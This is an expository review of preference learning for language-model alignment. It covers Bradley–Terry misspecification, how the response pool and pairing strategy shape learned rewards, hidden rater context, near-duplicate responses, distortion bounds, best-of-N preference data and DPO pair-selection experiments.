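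A model that isn't flexible enough to represent the true scores can only approximate them, so its ranking can depend on which pairs are compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number, and any change that makes the first response more probable makes the second less probable. When 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the first response and the third, training makes the first more probable, and the second, which is the best, ends up ranked last. With ten comparisons of each pair, the best response ranks first, but the other two are still in the wrong order.

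With limited data, the choice of pairs affects how accurate the scores are, even if the Bradley–Terry model is true. Pukdee and colleagues proved an error bound that shrinks as the compared pairs become better connected to the responses the reward model will be tested on. In simulations, they varied the rejected responses from mostly very poor to mostly very good. Both extremes gave poor connectivity, which reliably went with low accuracy.

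They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. Two safety-focused datasets were poorly connected to the test data and gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A third, SHP, was much better connected and gave 78.4%, although its reward model separated responses by smaller margins. UltraFeedback, which had the advantage of matching the test data, gave 82.2%.

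The invariance also assumes that the preference rates themselves stay fixed, which fails when labels come from the source of a response. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected sources produce the response. In the earlier example, the larger model used bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. If responses differ only in whether they have bullet points, having them is worth $\ln(0.8/0.3) - \ln(0.2/0.7)$, or about 2.2 points of score. If the developer replaces the smaller model with one that uses bullet points 90% of the time, they are worth −0.8. The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right in both datasets, yet the two reward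 models disagree about bullet points.

In edited pairs, the chosen response depends on the rejected one, which Pukdee and colleagues take as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

### Frequent pairs get the better fit

For $n$ responses to a prompt, the Bradley–Terry model has only $n-1$ free parameters, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. Those parameters have to fit $n(n-1)/2$ preference rates, one for each pair, so with ten responses, nine parameters have to fit 45 rates. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes this as trading expressive power for simplicity.

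For one prompt, the theorem by Pukdee and colleagues mentioned earlier says that the average loss equals

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + \sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\, D\big(P_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big),$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that are between responses $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ is the rate at which raters prefer $i$, and $C$ does not depend on the scores. The function

$$D(p \,\|\, s) = p\ln\frac{p}{s} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-s}$$

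is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two probabilities. It is zero when the predicted rate $s$ equals the real rate $p$. A mismatch on a pair that makes up 10% of the data therefore counts ten times as much as the same mismatch on a pair that makes up 1%.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the mismatch. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which follows the Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting ones for both sets. But the predicted preference rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the set that doesn't follow the model, compared with 2.8 for the set that does.

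### Ranking by average win rate

If a developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a pool, there is a simple rule for how the reward model will rank them. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of the pool that is response $i$. The frequency of each pair is then proportional to $\mu_i\mu_j$. At the best fit, a tiny change in any score leaves the loss unchanged, so its derivative with respect to $r_i$ is zero:

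$$\mu_i \sum_j \mu_j \big[P_{ij} - \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big] = 0.$$

Dividing by $\mu_i$ and rearranging gives

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The left side, which we call $W_i$, is the rate at which response $i$ beats a random response from the pool, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The right side is the model's prediction of this rate. It is the same increasing function of the score $r_i$ for every response, so a response with a higher $W_i$ must have a higher score.

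Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when all pairs are equally common, the reward model ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals voters rank below it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a version of this result in which some responses count more than others.

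The ranking can change with the pool because win rates are averaged over the pool. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If A, B and C make up equal shares of the pool, A's average win rate is $(0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567$.

| Response | Average win rate with equal shares | Average win rate with shares of 45%, 45% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.567 | 0.555 |
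| B | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.317 | 0.253 |

The reward model ranks A first when C is rare and B first when C is common. If A and B have equal shares, the order switches when C reaches about 22% of the pool. Adding poor responses to a pool of mostly good ones can therefore move B above A, even though raters prefer A to B just as often as before.

Pairing responses deliberately can have a much larger effect. The next table gives the preference rates that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts under three sampling policies. Under the last policy, the developer always compares a good response with the poor one.

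| Comparison | Real rate | Equal shares | Shares of 45%, 45% and 10% | A and B compared only with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 44% | 56% | 7% |
| A beats C | 60% | 76% | 79% | 60% |
| B beats C | 95% | 79% | 76% | 95% |

In the last column, the model fits every pair in its training data perfectly but is badly wrong about the one pair it never saw. Checking it on held-out pairs from the same dataset would not reveal the problem. The rule about average win rates over a shared pool doesn't apply here, because the set of opponents a response faces depends on the response. The same is true of pairs made by best-of-N sampling.

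### Raters who disagree

Preference rates like these can come from people who are each perfectly consistent. Suppose A is a concise answer, B is a detailed one, and C is the detailed answer padded with repetition. The raters fall into three groups:

| Share of raters | Ranking | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C | Brevity |
| 35% | B, C, A | Detail without padding |
| 5% | C, B, A | As much text as possible |

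Together, the raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. Padded answers help B because nearly everyone prefers B to C, while the 40% of raters who dislike short answers prefer even a padded one to A. C therefore acts much like a decoy for B, even if no rater sees all three answers or changes their preferences. A researcher who looked at which attributes the reward model favours would conclude from one pool that raters like detail and from the other that they like brevity.

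Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or random variation in the rater's judgement. They show that the reward model still ranks responses by their average value despite hidden context if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response.

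Hidden context does harm when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If mentioning the grant is one point worse for each of 80% of users and twenty points better for each of the other 20%, the average gain is 3.2 points, but the response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons.

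No method can reliably recover the average value raters place on a response from anonymous comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues show this with an example in which two equally sized groups of raters compare two responses and, overall, choose the first a third of the time. Everyone may mildly prefer the second response, or one group may almost always choose the second while the other chooses the first about two-thirds of the time. The labels look the same in both cases, but the average values can be arbitrarily far apart, because raters who almost always choose a response may value it only slightly more than that choice rate requires, or enormously more.

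Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, at least helps to detect hidden context. Instead of one score, the model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, such as a mean and a variance. The researchers then calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within a response}}.$$

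They tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when a model was trained on both without labels showing which was which. In a version of the method with a more flexible distribution, scoring responses by the low end of their distribution led the reward model to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety training 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. It was also two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

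Like apparent importance, $r^2$ depends on the spread of the pool. If raters' scores for each response have a variance of 1 and the mean scores of the responses have a variance of 4, $r^2$ is 0.8. If a developer then keeps only the better responses, and the variance of the mean scores falls to 1, $r^2$ falls to 0.5, even though raters disagree no more than before.

The ranking changes more easily when the top responses are close. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two groups of users and three responses, in which raising the third response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The groups' opposing tastes nearly cancel, so one of those two beats the other only 50.2% of the time, and their average win rates differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

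Shirali and colleagues also use answers from 5,101 people whom the Pew Research Center asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all four answers were equally common in the pool, a middling answer had the highest average win rate, even though it was only the second or third choice of each political group. When the answers' shares of the pool changed moderately, a different answer ranked first. Each person gave only one answer, so Shirali and colleagues had to infer the pairwise preferences from a model.

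### Preferences whose order never changes

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study how far the pool can alter the ranking in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). This relative of DPO rewards a model for producing responses that beat those in the pool, and penalises it for moving too far from a reference model. The best solution gives response $i$ a probability proportional to

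$$\pi^{\text{ref}}_i\, e^{\lambda W_i},$$

where $\pi^{\text{ref}}_i$ is its probability under the reference model, $W_i$ is its average win rate, and a larger $\lambda$ permits larger changes. If the reference model finds all the responses equally likely, IPO therefore ranks them exactly as the reward model does in the derivation above.

For any fixed shares of responses in the pool, Chen and colleagues construct preferences for which a response that beats every other one head to head fails to rank first. But if such a response exists, it will rank first when it makes up a large enough majority of the pool, because it wins half of the comparisons with itself and every other response wins less than half against it. A developer would have to know the best response already to build this pool deliberately, but a well-trained model tends to produce good responses more often than poor ones.

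The ranking can change a lot even if the head-to-head preferences contain no cycles. Suppose response 1 beats responses 2, 3 and 4 51% of the time each, response 2 beats responses 3 and 4 99% of the time, and response 3 beats response 4 99% of the time. Response 1 ranks first in a pool that is nearly all response 2, second in one that is nearly all response 3, and third in one that is nearly all response 4. Chen and colleagues prove that for any number of responses, there are preferences for which the choice of pool can put the best response in any position but last. They also prove that for some preferences without cycles, no pool gives a fully correct ranking.

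None of this can happen if the preferences are strongly transitive. This means that whenever raters tend to prefer $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, they prefer $i$ to $k$ at least as often as they prefer $i$ to $j$ or $j$ to $k$:

$$P_{ik} \ge \max(P_{ij}, P_{jk}).$$

A better response then does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high in every pool. The choice of pool therefore can't reverse their ranking under either a reward model or IPO, provided that the developer draws both responses independently. The example with the padded answer breaks the condition because A beats C only 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If A beat C at least 95% of the time, no change in the shares could put B above A.

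All Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive, but so are many others. The ranking therefore stays the same across pools in more cases than the scores do. For DPO, Chen and colleagues prove that the scores are the same in every pool only if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true. When a pool consists almost entirely of two responses, the model has to match the preference rate for that pair, so scores that are best in every pool must match the rate for every pair.

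In IPO, the size of the gaps between responses depends on the pool even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 1, 0 and −4. A's average win rate exceeds B's by 0.158 when the three have equal shares of the pool, and by 0.209 when their shares are 45%, 45% and 10%. A and B both nearly always beat C, so comparisons with C do little to separate them, and the gap is wider when C is rarer. IPO would therefore favour A over B more strongly in the second pool. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, moving a pool towards its better responses always widens such gaps. Wider gaps make the trained model's output less varied, and the effect can compound if that model then supplies the next round of pairs.

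It is unclear how often real preferences are strongly transitive. Chen and colleagues built sets of four responses from HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with ratings on several attributes, and used a randomly chosen attribute to decide which response was preferred in each pair. They obtained 4,924 strongly transitive sets and 118 with cycles. These counts leave out sets that have no cycles but are not strongly transitive, such as the example with the padded answer. The small cyclic share that Xing found in Chatbot Arena votes is limited evidence for the same reason, since a ranking can depend on the pool even when there are no cycles.

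### Near-copies in the pool

Near-copies change the makeup of the response pool without adding much information. If a model has many ways of writing one kind of answer, that kind counts more heavily in every other response's average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes the scores, and they prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense.

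They illustrate this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

One dataset of 1,000 comparisons drew equally on the three topics. Another added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which is nearly the same as food. The standard reward model scored romance highest on average when trained on the first dataset, and art highest when trained on the second.

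Average win rates predict this result. If annotators always follow their interests, romance beats art 70% of the time, art beats food 70% of the time, and food beats romance 60% of the time. With equal shares, the average win rates are 0.53 for romance, 0.50 for art and 0.47 for food. When food makes up half of the pool, they are 0.50 for romance, 0.55 for art and 0.475 for food. Art overtakes romance because it beats food 70% of the time, while romance beats food only 40% of the time.

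To correct for this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They measure closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A response and its near-copy then split roughly the weight that the original would have had alone. With this weighting, each of the three topics scored about the same in both Paris datasets.

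The weighting makes the ranking more stable, but the weights still reflect a choice about how much each opponent counts. If A, B and the padded answer C each represented a third of the possible responses, the weighted method would put B first even in a pool where C was rare. There are many ways to go wrong, so poor answers may also be more varied than good ones and receive more total weight. Procaccia and colleagues caution that their case study does not show how common the problem is. A model asked only to describe Paris would probably not produce answers that divide so sharply by topic.

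### How much worse off users can be

A changed ranking matters less if users like the new top response almost as much as the old one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss as "distortion". They divide the highest average value any permitted model could give users by the average value the trained model gives them, and take the worst case. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average value that was possible.

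Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. Values run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\kappa d)$, where $d$ is the difference in value and a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. When each user supplies only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

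At $\kappa = 5$, where users almost always notice the largest possible difference, the bound is about 2.5. More consistent choices make it worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound no matter how the developer samples the pairs. It searches for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time, instead of fitting one score per response. In the example with the padded answer, it would always choose A if that were permitted, regardless of the share of padded answers, because A beats both of the others.

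The usual approach of fitting a reward model and then training on it has a distortion of at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large and the trained model can move any distance from the reference model. This is roughly twice the optimal distortion. Developers normally limit how far the model can move, and the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with $\kappa$. If they also choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed $\kappa$. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

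Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal bound to many overlapping groups of users at once, with a method that can give different groups different responses. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. But people can disagree in far fewer ways about four coffees than about long written answers.

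## How does picking the best of several samples change the learned reward?

Developers still often use best-of-N sampling to choose which responses to pair. *Judging the Justification* (2026), for example, trains a model judge on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight candidates. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data*, Pukdee and colleagues apply their theory to work out what a reward model learns from pairs like these. They assume that a single hidden reward ranks all responses without ties, and that the judge always picks the response with the highest reward.

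The chosen response is always the best of N samples, but there are several ways to pick the rejected one:

| Variant | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Best against random | A random one of the other N − 1 samples |
| Best against worst | The worst of the same N samples |
| Best against an independent draw | A fresh sample from the same pool |
| Best against an independent worst | The worst of a fresh set of N samples |

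Developers use the variants that draw both responses from the same N samples. When N is 2, these variants are all the same as an ordinary comparison of two responses. The independent variants are useful mainly for mathematical analysis, because they have exact solutions.

### A formula for the learned score

Let $F(y)$ be the share of the pool that is no better than response $y$, counting $y$ itself, and let $F^-(y)$ be the share that is strictly worse. The best of N samples is $y$ if all N are no better than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$. The chance of this is the chance that all N are no better, minus the chance that all N are strictly worse:

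$$P_{\text{BoN}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

With an independent draw, the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources, so the earlier log-ratio formula for the learned score applies. Here it gives

$$r(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)},$$

where $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the response's share of the pool. A response scores highly if selection produces it much more often than the pool does. The ratio inside the logarithm always rises with a response's rank in the pool, so the learned scores put the responses in the same order as the hidden reward.

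### Four equally likely responses

Suppose the pool contains four responses, each with a 25% share. Keeping the better of N = 2 samples yields the worst, third-best, second-best and best response with probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The learned reward gap between the best and second-best is $\ln(7/5)$, or about 0.34. The table gives the gaps for larger N.

| N | Chance that selection yields the best response | Gap, best to second | Gap, second to third | Gap, third to worst |
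|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.99 | 1.47 | 2.71 |
| 8 | 90% | 2.24 | 3.21 | 5.54 |

The order is right in every row, but the sizes of the gaps change with N even though the responses are the same. The gaps don't depend on how much better one response is than another. The table would be the same whether the hidden reward put the top two responses 0.01 or 10 points apart.

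The gaps are therefore a poor measure of how strongly anyone prefers a response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they imply that the best response beats the second-best 58% of the time when N is 2 and 90% of the time when N is 8, even though the judge always prefers the best. These percentages are below 100% because the rejected response is drawn independently and is sometimes better than the chosen one. Excluding pairs of identical responses, this happens in 29% of pairs when N is 2 and 3.5% when N is 8.

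Near ties can therefore have a large effect. Suppose the top two responses are equally good, and the judge always breaks the tie in favour of the longer one. The longer response then gets a bonus of 0.34 points when N is 2 and 2.24 when N is 8. If the judge broke ties at random, the bonus would be zero for any N.

The gaps also depend on how the rejected response is chosen. With an independent worst, the formula uses a response's chance of being the worst of N instead of its share of the pool. When N is 2, the three gaps become 1.44, 1.02 and 1.44. Suppose the worst response differs from the third only in containing a factual error, and the best differs from the second only in having better formatting. The reward model penalises the error 3.3 times as much as the poorer formatting with an independent draw, but penalises both equally with an independent worst.

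### When every label is certain

These exact gaps don't apply to the variants that developers use. When both responses come from the same N samples and the judge makes no mistakes, the chosen response is better in every pair. Widening the gap then always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so no finite gap fits best. How far the scores spread depends on how flexible the reward model is and how often each pair occurs.

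*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* proves that if the scores are bounded, the gaps learned from the practical variants approach those learned from the matching independent variants as $N$ grows. For best against random, the average squared difference is at most a constant divided by $N - 1$. For best against worst, it shrinks exponentially in $N$.

The result for best against random is mainly useful for very large N. If scores must lie between −5 and 5, the constant in the proof is above three million, so the bound is uninformative until N reaches several thousand. The real difference may be much smaller than the bound, but the proof does not show that the four-response figures are close to what a developer would get with N = 4.

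### Does the size of a gap matter?

If developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several outputs, the sizes of the gaps between its scores make no difference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore argues that a reward model needs to rank outputs in their true order but doesn't need to predict preference rates accurately.

The sizes do matter in reinforcement learning, which typically maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This makes a response's probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model produces the four responses equally often and $\beta$ is 1, training on the scores above reproduces the best-of-N distribution exactly, so the model produces the best response 44% of the time with data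 from N = 2 and 90% with data from N = 8.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) approach the same connection from the other direction in *BOND*, showing that best-of-N sampling is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that is essentially $\log F(y)$ and a penalty of $1/(N-1)$. Because the logarithm is steepest at low values, this reward discourages bad responses more than it encourages excellent ones. This steepness also causes the wide gap at the bottom of the four-response table.

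Sessa and colleagues see the dependence on rank alone as an advantage and conjecture that it makes a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward. *InfAlign* (2024) also deliberately discards the gaps between the original scores. It replaces each score with the share of the starting model's responses that it matches or beats.

Training on raw scores can also put too much weight on small differences between good responses. In an example from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), it multiplies the probability of a marginally better response by ten, relative to one that was already very good. Transforming the scores to flatten differences between good responses reduces that factor to 1.01.

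Gaps between scores can also be too small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the model being trained is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores more widely can improve the model faster.

Developers often rescale scores before training, which removes much of the effect of N. If they divide the four scores by their standard deviation, raising N from 2 to 8 changes the gap at the top from 0.46 to 0.54 and the gap at the bottom from 1.49 to 1.34. Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of the pool's composition, which can widen some gaps while narrowing others.

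### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

A larger N has a benefit and a cost for learning from limited data. The benefit is a wider margin, meaning the gap between two learned scores. Estimation error can reverse the order of two responses only if it exceeds the margin between them. For best against an independent draw, the margin is

$$N \log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + B_N,$$

where $B_N$ stays bounded as N grows, so margins grow roughly in proportion to N.

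Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margins separately by training on two sets of scores that ranked 16 items identically. One set kept the original gaps, some of which were tiny, and the other spaced the items evenly. Training on the evenly spaced scores gave higher accuracy, especially with few comparisons and on pairs whose original scores were close.

The cost of a larger N is lower connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in a test. For any two reward models $f$ and $g$, let $\Delta f - \Delta g$ be how much they disagree about the gap between two responses. Connectivity is

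$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2]}.$$

If it is close to zero, two reward models can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree badly on the test pairs, so the training data can't show which is right.

As N grows, the best response appears in almost every pair. In the four-response example with an independent draw, comparisons of the two worst responses fall from one in 12 pairs when N is 2 to one in 768 when N is 8. If the second response is instead the worst of an independent set of samples, nearly all pairs eventually match the best response against the worst, and the middle responses hardly appear.

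The loss of connectivity therefore depends heavily on how the rejected response is chosen. Suppose the reward model can give each response any score, and the test uses all six pairs equally often. If the rejected response is an independent draw, connectivity falls from 0.72 when N is 2 to 0.50 when N is 8. It never goes below 0.5, because every response is still compared with the best one. If the rejected response is the worst of an independent set of samples, connectivity falls from 0.91 to 0.16 over the same range.

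The lower ranks can be hard to learn even with an independent draw. When N is 8, the best response beats the third about 99.6% of the time and the worst more than 99.99% of the time. Because both results are nearly certain, they provide little evidence about whether the third response is better than the worst.

The accuracy bound in *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* combines the two effects. Its error term is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$ and also shrinks as the dataset grows. The researchers conclude that a larger $N$ is worthwhile when labels are scarce, and that a smaller $N$ is better when labels are cheap, because it yields more pairs from the same number of generated responses.

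### Putting responses in between

Changing N affects every margin, but changing the pool can widen particular ones. Each margin depends on the ratio of $F(y)$ to $F(y')$, which rises when more of the pool falls between the two responses in quality. The researchers call the difference $F(y) - F(y')$ the "between mass", although it also includes the better response's own share.

Suppose a pool contains a harmful response, a mediocre one, an acceptable one and an excellent one. The table uses N = 4 and an independent draw.

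| Shares of the pool (harmful, mediocre, acceptable, excellent) | Gap, acceptable to harmful | Gap, excellent to acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 40%, 40% | 5.77 | 1.92 |
| 10%, 60%, 15%, 15% | 7.54 | 0.53 |

Adding mediocre responses makes the harmful response look worse relative to the acceptable one and makes excellence look much less important, even though the judge's values haven't changed.

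The same share of the pool between two responses also adds more to the margin near the bottom of the pool. Moving from the 25th percentile to the 50th adds about 0.69 to the margin for each unit of N, while moving from the 75th to the 100th adds about 0.29.

The researchers suggest shaping the pool of responses to suit the task. For safety, it should contain many mediocre responses that are not obviously dangerous. For reasoning, it should contain many nearly correct solutions, which requires a generator that is good but not perfect. For general use, it should cover the range from middling to excellent.

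### What the experiments found

The researchers first tested the effect of N on synthetic data, with 16 items, a known reward and an independent draw. Larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

They then used prompts from UltraFeedback, with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was the judge, and the new reward model was a single trainable layer on top of a fixed Llama model. Larger N again helped when pairs were scarce. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though N = 2 needed only half as many generated responses (16,384 instead of 32,768).

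Unlike in the synthetic data, N = 2 never overtook larger N. The researchers suggest that connectivity mattered less because the test did not cover all responses evenly. Pairing the best response with the worst outperformed pairing it with a random one when pairs were scarce, and the two methods performed similarly when pairs were plentiful.

A quarter as many pairs does not necessarily mean less work for annotators. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. The researchers say it takes at most about $\log_2 N$, which would be four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best response for 2,048 pairs this way would take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the larger dataset with N = 2. The advice to use a larger N when labels are scarce therefore depends on people being able to pick the best of many responses quickly, which may be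 realistic for images but less so for essays.

To test the effect of the pool, the researchers made some quality levels more or less common in it. They ranked the responses to each prompt by score and selected a band covering 30 percentiles. To make the band more common, they kept every response inside it and a fifth of those outside, which raised its share of the pool to about 68%. To make it less common, they kept every response outside it and a fifth of those inside, which reduced its share to about 8%. They then made 512 pairs using the best-against-random method with N = 4 and averaged the results over ten runs.

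| Test | What improved accuracy | What reduced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses, or fewer low-scoring ones |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Fewer middle-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| General (UltraFeedback) | Fewer middle- to high-scoring responses | More middle- to high-scoring responses |

The safety result is the most convincing because adding the same amount to the bottom and top of the pool had opposite effects, as the theory predicts.

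In mathematics, the generator was already strong, with most responses scoring around 25. The wrong answers in the test averaged about 15 and the right ones about 25. The researchers argue that picking the best of several samples raised the pool's scores and left too few responses between those two averages. This explanation fits the theory, but the result was hard to predict because "middle-scoring" responses in this pool were quite good.

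A change in quality spread could also explain the general result more simply. Concentrating the pool in one band narrows the spread, and thinning out a band usually widens it. Either change could affect accuracy regardless of where the band lies.

In all of these experiments with real prompts, accuracy means agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2, which also selected the training pairs. The experiments therefore show how well a new reward model can learn an existing one's ranking, but they don't test whether people would agree with that ranking. In mathematics, Skywork often scored wrong answers above right ones, so the researchers kept only test pairs in which it scored the right answer at least two points higher.

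### More than one hidden reward

The proof that selection preserves the order also assumes a single hidden reward. In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer a concise answer, then a detailed one, then a padded one, while the other 40% put the concise answer last. Suppose the three answers are equally common, a random rater picks the best of N, and the rejected answer is an independent draw. When N is 2, selection yields the detailed answer 41% of the time and the concise one 38%, so the detailed answer gets the higher score. When N is 3, the order reverses, with the detailed answer at 41% and the concise one at 44%. As N grows, the ranking approaches an ordering by the share of raters who like each answer best, so the padded answer's presence gradually stops raising the detailed one's rank.

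### When the judge makes mistakes

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) designed an earlier method, *West-of-N*, for judges that make mistakes. They trained a preference model on human comparisons, used it to pick the best and worst of 64 new responses to each prompt, and trained a reward model on a mixture of the human and new pairs. They prove that if the preference model's predicted preference rates are always within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, the chance that the best-and-worst pair is in the right order approaches at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as N, the number of responses sampled per prompt, grows. With errors of up to 10 percentage points, at least 80% of the new labels would be correct in that limit.

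Larger N helps here because the compared responses are further apart in quality, so a fallible judge is less likely to confuse them and the labels become more accurate. The later theory gives a different reason. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. Its last column shows how often a separate judge preferred the reward model's pick from 64 summaries to a single summary from the same generator.

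| Training pairs | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random samples, labelled by the model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

A perfect judge would order every added pair correctly. With the judge used here, adding pairs that match the best sample against a random one lowered the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons but made it better at choosing among new summaries. Pace and colleagues think this kind of discrepancy arises partly because the human comparisons used responses from other sources, while the new pairs came from the generator.

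They also warn that a very large N could select responses that exploit the preference model's errors, but they saw no resulting decline up to N = 64.

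## What happens in training when the gap or the source of pairs is varied?

Most experiments on this question use direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is a response's probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a fixed reference model (usually the starting model), and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the two together.

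The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.5 when training starts and about 0.05 once $u$ reaches 3. A pair the model already separates well therefore has little further influence.

The usual benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

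### Wider gaps help up to a point

A common recipe is to take five responses and pair the one a reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses from 5 to 200 for four versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The results fluctuated or got worse, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They then picked seven of the 200 responses to each prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations either side of it. They trained each of the four models on all 21 possible pairings, and the best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing it with the response two standard deviations above the mean gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points better than pairing the highest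 with the lowest. The win rate fell to 34.63% with a small gap, when the responses two and one standard deviations above the mean were paired.

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also have flaws that the model would rarely repeat, in which case learning to avoid them would help little.

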